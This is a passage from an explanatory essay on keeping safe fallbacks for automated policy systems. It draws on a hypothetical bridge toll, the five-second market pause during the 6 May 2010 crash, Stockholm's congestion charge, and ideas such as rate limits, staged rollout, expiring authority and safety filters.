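Drivers' responses to the switch can also undo the fallback. Suppose 5,000 cars an hour want to cross, and a quarter of the drivers under the one-fifth ban borrow or buy a second car with a different plate. Then 4,250 cars an hour arrive and the ban has failed. The danger grows when many systems fall back at once. After the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, regulators' staff noted that many trading firms have their own rules for pausing when markets look abnormal. One firm's withdrawal may hardly matter, but if many withdraw together, buyers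 disappear and prices collapse. Closing forty toll roads on the same morning would pose a similar danger, even if closing any one of them were safe.

Making the fallback familiar can help people accept it. Pilots accepted the F-16's automatic recovery partly because it used the manoeuvre they had learned in training. The city could publish the terms of the ban years ahead, rehearse it, and exempt nurses and buses from the start. But drivers who know the rules also have time to buy a second car, so the city's proof would have to account for evasion, as the proof for the ban on half of cars does.

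The harm of withdrawing a system justifies keeping it running only if continuing under a false model would do less harm. When an ambulance route is blocked, switching to the fallback will usually be better. But the harm of switching grows with every year the city relies on the system, so a city that has not worked out its fallback early may later find both choices unacceptable.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

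An automatic fallback in a social system also had one of its clearest successes during the 2010 crash. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates their final findings to 30 September 2010. The blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints the lessons they drew.

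One lesson was that a large automated sell order can cause extreme price movements, especially if the algorithm ignores price. Other algorithms reacted, and buyers withdrew. Trading volume was high, but the staff warned that high volume is not a reliable sign that buyers are available, so anyone watching it could have been falsely reassured.

The fall affected the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in it for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, traders used the pause to enter, change or cancel orders, and the rally that followed restored order. CME has an interest in that account, but the regulators' staff also cited the pause as an example of how stopping a market can help. How much of the recovery the pause caused remains uncertain, because there is no way to observe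 the same day without it.

It was only partly successful. Market-wide circuit breakers existed, but the fall did not trigger them. Individual shares had no comparable pause, and some traded at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that can be as low as a penny. Exchanges later cancelled trades more than 60% away from a reference price. Regulators then introduced a five-minute pause for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

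The pause worked for several reasons. The exchange had data within fractions of a second, so almost no harm built up before the alarm. The safeguard covered one contract with one price. Traders understood what a pause meant, and many used pauses of their own. The pause also caused little disruption, because hardly anyone depends on trading during a particular five seconds. Most importantly, it could remove the danger because the trading itself was causing it.

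The bridge lacks that last feature. If the city pauses the toll, cars keep coming at 5,300 an hour, and the queue passes 500 in 23 minutes. Five seconds is also long enough for an algorithm to reset, but people need far longer to change decisions such as where to live. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought five seconds could be too short even in markets after major news. Pauses should therefore work best for systems that do harm through their own rapid actions, such as software that sends out thousands of debt notices a day. They work badly for systems that, like the toll, hold back a pressure that exists without them.

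### Keeping a fallback within reach

Where a city cannot prove all four premises, it can still limit how far it moves from a state it knows how to manage.

Limiting how fast policy can change is the simplest way to keep a safe state to return to. If the system can change its average everyday toll by at most 25 cents a quarter, and an alarm takes nine months, the city has to reverse a change of at most 75 cents. The emergency toll would need an exemption. Slower policy should also slow the drift in behaviour, which makes the drift harder to detect. By the cube-root formula for steady drift, halving the speed of the drift lengthens the detection delay by 59%, but behaviour has still moved 21% less by the time of the alarm. The limit doesn't prevent changes in behaviour that continue while the toll stays the same. The case for it rests more on this arithmetic than on any trial.

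There is better evidence for introducing a policy in stages. Stockholm's seven-month trial of its congestion charge predicted the following years well. After adjusting for employment, fuel prices and exempt vehicles, Börjesson and colleagues estimated that the charge reduced traffic by 29.7% in 2006 and by between 27.5% and 30.7% in each of the next five years. Traffic responded less to later increases in the charge, which suggests that a trial predicts the effects of the policy it tested better than those of an extension. Stages also preserve a fallback for a while, because roads that have not yet joined keep their old timetables and staff. The city could keep this fallback permanently by leaving a few roads out.

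People have to use a human-run alternative to keep it in working order. The toll city could let staff set the tolls by hand for one week every quarter. They would stay in practice, and the city would learn how today's drivers respond to the fallback, which five-year-old records can't show. Stockholm came close to doing this unintentionally when it suspended its road charge every July from 2008. But July is one of the quietest months on its roads, and the charging system took no measurements while it was off. A useful rehearsal would have to include some busy weeks and count the cars.

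Dalrymple and colleagues propose that authority for verified AI systems should expire unless someone renews it, which forces a decision. Expiry also sets a date for a switch to a fallback, which must be as safe as the fallback for any other switch. Stockholm's trial ended on schedule, and a referendum and a change of government followed before the charge returned more than a year later. Stockholm could tolerate a year of almost normal traffic, but a morning without tolls would be too much for the toll city, so it should switch to the rehearsed hand-set schedule when its permit expires. US regulators used expiry more cautiously in 2010, when they introduced the pauses for individual shares as a pilot that ran only to 10 December. The default after that date was to return to the rules that the market had used until a few months before.

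The remaining option is to reduce the system's influence without shutting it down. Basel's rising capital multiplier does this for bank models, and in 2010 SEC staff were considering a similar design for shares, which would block trades outside a price band and let the rest continue. Hobbs and colleagues describe the engineering version, a filter that changes the main controller's action only as much as safety requires. On the bridge, the filter would set a minimum toll that rises with the queue. With $q$ cars waiting, the queue cannot pass 500 before the next reset if the toll in dollars is at least

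$$\frac{q}{50} - 5.$$

The software could then charge 1 dollar or more at 300 cars and 3 dollars or more at 400, whereas the original rule would require 6 dollars in both cases. Drivers would see the charge change gradually instead of jumping.

But the filter uses up the margin that protects the city if the model is wrong. Suppose 5,000 cars want to cross and each dollar keeps away 160 of them instead of 200. Under the original rule, a queue of 250 would take more than six hours to reach the limit, longer than any peak. Under the filter, it could pass the limit within half an hour. The city can recover much of the margin by designing the filter for a limit of 350 cars and charging 6 dollars whenever the queue is longer than that. If the model is right, the queue never exceeds 350, so the city knows an assumption has failed as soon as it does. At 160 cars per dollar, the city then has about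 two and a half hours before the junction is blocked.
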